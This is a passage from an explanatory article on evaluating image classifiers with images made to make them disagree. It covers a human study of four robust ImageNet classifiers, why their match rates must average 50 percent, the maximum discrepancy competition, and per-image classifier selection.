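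They chose four classifiers with high robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. For each of the six possible pairs, they searched BigGAN's latent space and found 168 images on which the two classifiers favoured different target classes. Each classifier belonged to three pairs, so it was a targeted model for 504 of the 1,008 images.

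The analysis covered sixty people, after a quality check removed four others. Each person judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes that the search had aimed for, and ten people saw each image. A person's choice matched the targeted classifier's about half of the time (51.3 percent for ResNet-101, 50.8 for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3 for Swin-L and 48.6 for ViT-B). It matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

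It is tempting to read this as four classifiers that do no better than a coin. But the average of the four figures had to be 50 percent. Each choice was between class A, which one targeted classifier had picked, and class B, which the other had picked, so it matched exactly one of them. The 10,080 choices therefore produced 10,080 matches. Each choice also counts as a trial for two classifiers, which makes 20,160 trials, and 10,080 out of 20,160 is one half. (Reznik and colleagues average within each participant first, which could shift the total very slightly. The four published figures add up to 200.0.)

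The design did not determine how the matches would divide among the four classifiers. No classifier stood out, although one could have. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities and who disagreed with each other as much as the real participants did. That classifier then matched 85.5 to 87.9 percent of choices on its own targeted images. If one classifier had matched 86 percent, the other three would have averaged 38 percent.

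The comparisons within pairs were just as even. In every pair, each classifier matched between 42.1 and 57.9 percent of the choices, and no pair differed significantly from an equal split. The confidence intervals for the four overall figures extend about four percentage points either way, so they rule out a large lead but not one of a few points.

Two further checks tested whether unclear images had hidden a better result. On images that all ten people put in the same class, the four classifiers matched 45.3 to 54.5 percent of people's choices. On choices that people marked as "certain", the range was 48.0 to 52.6 percent. The same arithmetic limits both results, so they again show only that no classifier did clearly better than the others, even when people all agreed or were certain.

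Reznik and colleagues also used a score that accounts for confidence. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation between a classifier's preferences and a person's. The score doesn't have to average zero over a pair, because each classifier ranks the images by its own confidence. It was 0.148 for ConvNeXt-L, 0.102 for ResNet-101, 0.074 for Swin-L and 0.021 for ViT-B, and only the first two were significantly above zero. The two convolutional networks therefore showed a weak tendency to be more confident when people agreed with them, but the differences between the four classifiers were not significant.

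### Targeted and non-targeted scores

Reznik and colleagues also had each classifier label the 504 images that the search made for pairs of the other three, and they compared those labels with people's choices. They then did the same for 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used in the search.

| Classifiers | Images | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| The four, as targeted models | 504 each | 48.6–51.3% |
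| The four, as non-targeted models | The other 504 | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |

A classifier that scores 70 percent in the last row is not necessarily better than one that scores 50 percent in the first, because the scores depend on which classifiers each search targeted. Suppose that three equally good classifiers each mislabel a different 1 percent of the images a generator can make. A search for disagreements between the first two returns images that one of them mislabels. If it returns equal numbers of each one's errors, both score 50 percent, while the third scores 100 percent. The third would also score 50 percent if the same kind of search targeted it and one of the others.

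Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar bias in tests of language models. They took four sets of questions, removed those that were easy for one chosen model, and scored 18 models on the rest. Scores fell furthest for models built on the same pretrained network as the chosen one, and the ranking depended on which model was chosen. On one set, most models answered 80 to 90 percent of the full list correctly, but none got above 45 percent when the strongest model was used for filtering. The scores were then so close that a few answers could move a model several places. Filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

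A fair comparison therefore uses the same images for every classifier and targets either all of them equally or none of them. The 17 further classifiers meet this condition when compared with one another. The four non-targeted scores don't fully meet it because each comes from a different set of 504 images. ResNet-101 matched people significantly more often than ViT-B and Swin-L on those scores, but differences between the image sets may explain some of that gap.

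The non-targeted scores do show how much of the mismatch is specific to individual classifiers. If other classifiers had no trouble with these images, they should have matched people about as well as people matched each other. The 17 classifiers matched an individual's choice 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3 percent of the time, a gap of 14 points (confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). A good part of what the search found was therefore specific to the targeted models, but part of it extends to robust classifiers in general.

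Robust accuracy did not predict which of the 17 classifiers agreed most with people. Reznik and colleagues calculated six rank correlations between two measures of agreement and the number of weights, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 classifiers, even a single correlation has to reach almost 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, the results rule out treating a high robustness ranking as evidence that a classifier draws its boundaries where people would.

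### Hybrids and forced choices

Because the search mixed the two target classes, some of the images are hybrids. Reznik and colleagues say that some images are easy to recognise and others are ambiguous or hard to describe. Someone who sees a shape that is part lion and part race car can still choose "lion" consistently and with certainty if the lion part is larger, so high agreement does not show that the label was correct.

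If participants had been able to answer "neither", some images would have counted against both classifiers, and the scores would not have had to average 50 percent. All four classifiers might have scored lower, possibly by different amounts.

Golan and colleagues allowed such answers in their earlier experiment with digits, where people rated 720 generated images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and 100 ordinary digits. The classifier that best predicted the ratings learned a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chose the digit whose autoencoder best accounted for the image. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a classifier that had also learned to model the images themselves. Neither classifier fully explained the human ratings. These results suggest that the four robust classifiers split evenly because of something they have in common, not because such images are generally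 unable to separate networks. It is not yet known whether a generative classifier would also do best on ImageNet.

Images made to provoke disagreement can distinguish networks that ordinary images cannot. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), Golan, Guo and colleagues asked people to judge how different pairs of computer-generated faces looked, and compared their answers with those of six networks. No network matched people's judgments significantly better than all the others on randomly chosen faces, but one did on faces made to divide the networks. That network had been trained to recover the graphics program's settings from the picture, which gave it an advantage because the same program had made the test faces. The researchers explicitly treat accuracy on such images as a statistic for comparing models, not as an absolute benchmark, and the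 50 percent scores should be read the same way.

None of these experiments measures safety in use. A camera will rarely photograph anything like a lion blended with a race car, and the eight classes in the ImageNet experiment were not chosen by how much harm confusing them would cause.

### Ranking classifiers on real photographs

The maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition by Wang and colleagues gets around the generator altogether. It starts from a large collection of unlabelled photographs, in their case 168,000 from Flickr, and runs as follows:

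1. Run every classifier on every photograph.
2. For each pair of classifiers, take the 30 photographs whose two labels are furthest apart in meaning, provided that both classifiers are confident.
3. Ask people whether each photograph contains the object that each classifier named.
4. Calculate each classifier's accuracy on the photographs for that pair, and divide one by the other.
5. Combine the ratios for all the pairs into one ranking.

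Step 5 gives each classifier i a score r_i that satisfies

$$r_i \propto \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ji}}\, r_j,$$

where a_ij is the accuracy of classifier i on the photographs that it shares with classifier j. Doing well against a strong opponent raises the score more than doing equally well against a weak one.

Eleven classifiers form 55 pairs, so people had to label 1,650 photographs, about 1 percent of the collection. They would still have to label only 1,650 if the collection held a billion. A twelfth classifier would add 330 photographs. The competition avoids the unequal targeting described above because every classifier is targeted by the same number of opponents. It also avoids the forced choice, since the two yes-or-no questions let a photograph count for both classifiers or against both.

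The competition's ranking was close to the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, although the two rankings they print give 0.87. The two most accurate classifiers took the top two places in the competition, in reverse order. PNASNet-5-Large moved the most, falling from third to seventh. VGG16BN finished one place above ResNet101, although its ImageNet accuracy is four points lower.

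With 30 photographs per pair, a single accuracy figure can easily be off by 15 points or more. The overall ranking was fairly stable once each pair had more than 15 photographs, but moves of one or two places deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues recommend the competition as a complement to ordinary accuracy, since it gives no absolute measure and assumes that the competitors are all reasonably good. The method has since been applied to language models. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses it to pick test questions for eight of them, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score language models' answers.

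The competition still doesn't measure how often two classifiers disagree. It selects the 30 most extreme disagreements for each pair, whether the pair disagrees on 500 photographs or 50,000. With a small change, it could estimate the difference in accuracy. This would mean counting all the disagreements, which needs no labels, and then labelling a random sample of them. Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 20 percent of the photographs. People label 1,200 of these at random and find that only A is right on 45 percent and only B is right on 35 percent. A is then more accurate by 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 3. Sampling from all the photographs instead would take about 6,000 labels for the same precision.

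Choosing photographs adaptively can save more labelling. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses the agreements and disagreements among many candidate models to decide which item people should label next. On 26 benchmark tasks, it reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by upwards of 70 percent compared with the previous best method. All these estimates hold for the operating distribution only if the collection resembles it, and photographs from Flickr may not resemble what a car's camera or a hospital scanner records.

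### Choosing a classifier for each image

If classifier A is better on some kinds of image and B on others, a developer may be able to use both, with a third program choosing between them for each image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues built such a selector to test whether DiffGAN's images are useful. An industrial partner had told them about autonomous vehicles that switch between classifiers this way.

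They represented each image by its VGG16 features and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict which of the two classifiers would be right. For each of the four MNIST pairs, they trained one selector on 700 labelled disagreements from DiffGAN and another on 700 from DRfuzz, leaving out images that both classifiers got wrong. Each pair's test set had 100 images from each program.

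The selectors trained on DiffGAN's images chose correctly 79 to 87 percent of the time, and those trained on DRfuzz's images 70 to 78 percent. Always choosing classifier B is a fairer baseline than guessing, which would give 50 percent, because B was usually the correct one. If the test images had the same proportions as the table of splits above, always choosing B would have been correct about 66 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The DiffGAN selectors clearly learned something beyond this rule, but the DRfuzz selectors may have learned very little beyond it.

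The gain on ordinary images would be small. B alone was right on at most 53 of the first pair's 82 disagreements on test images. A selector that was right on 87 percent of them would get about 71, which adds 18 correct labels in 10,000, or 0.18 percentage points. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the selector only on generated disagreements, so even this gain assumes that it works as well on real ones.

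They also suggest that a selector can save computing time, since the system runs one classifier per image instead of two. That could be true when the classifiers are large and the selector is small. In this experiment, each classifier in the first pair had about 330,000 weights, while the selector, VGG16, has many millions, so running both classifiers on every image would have taken less computation than choosing between them.
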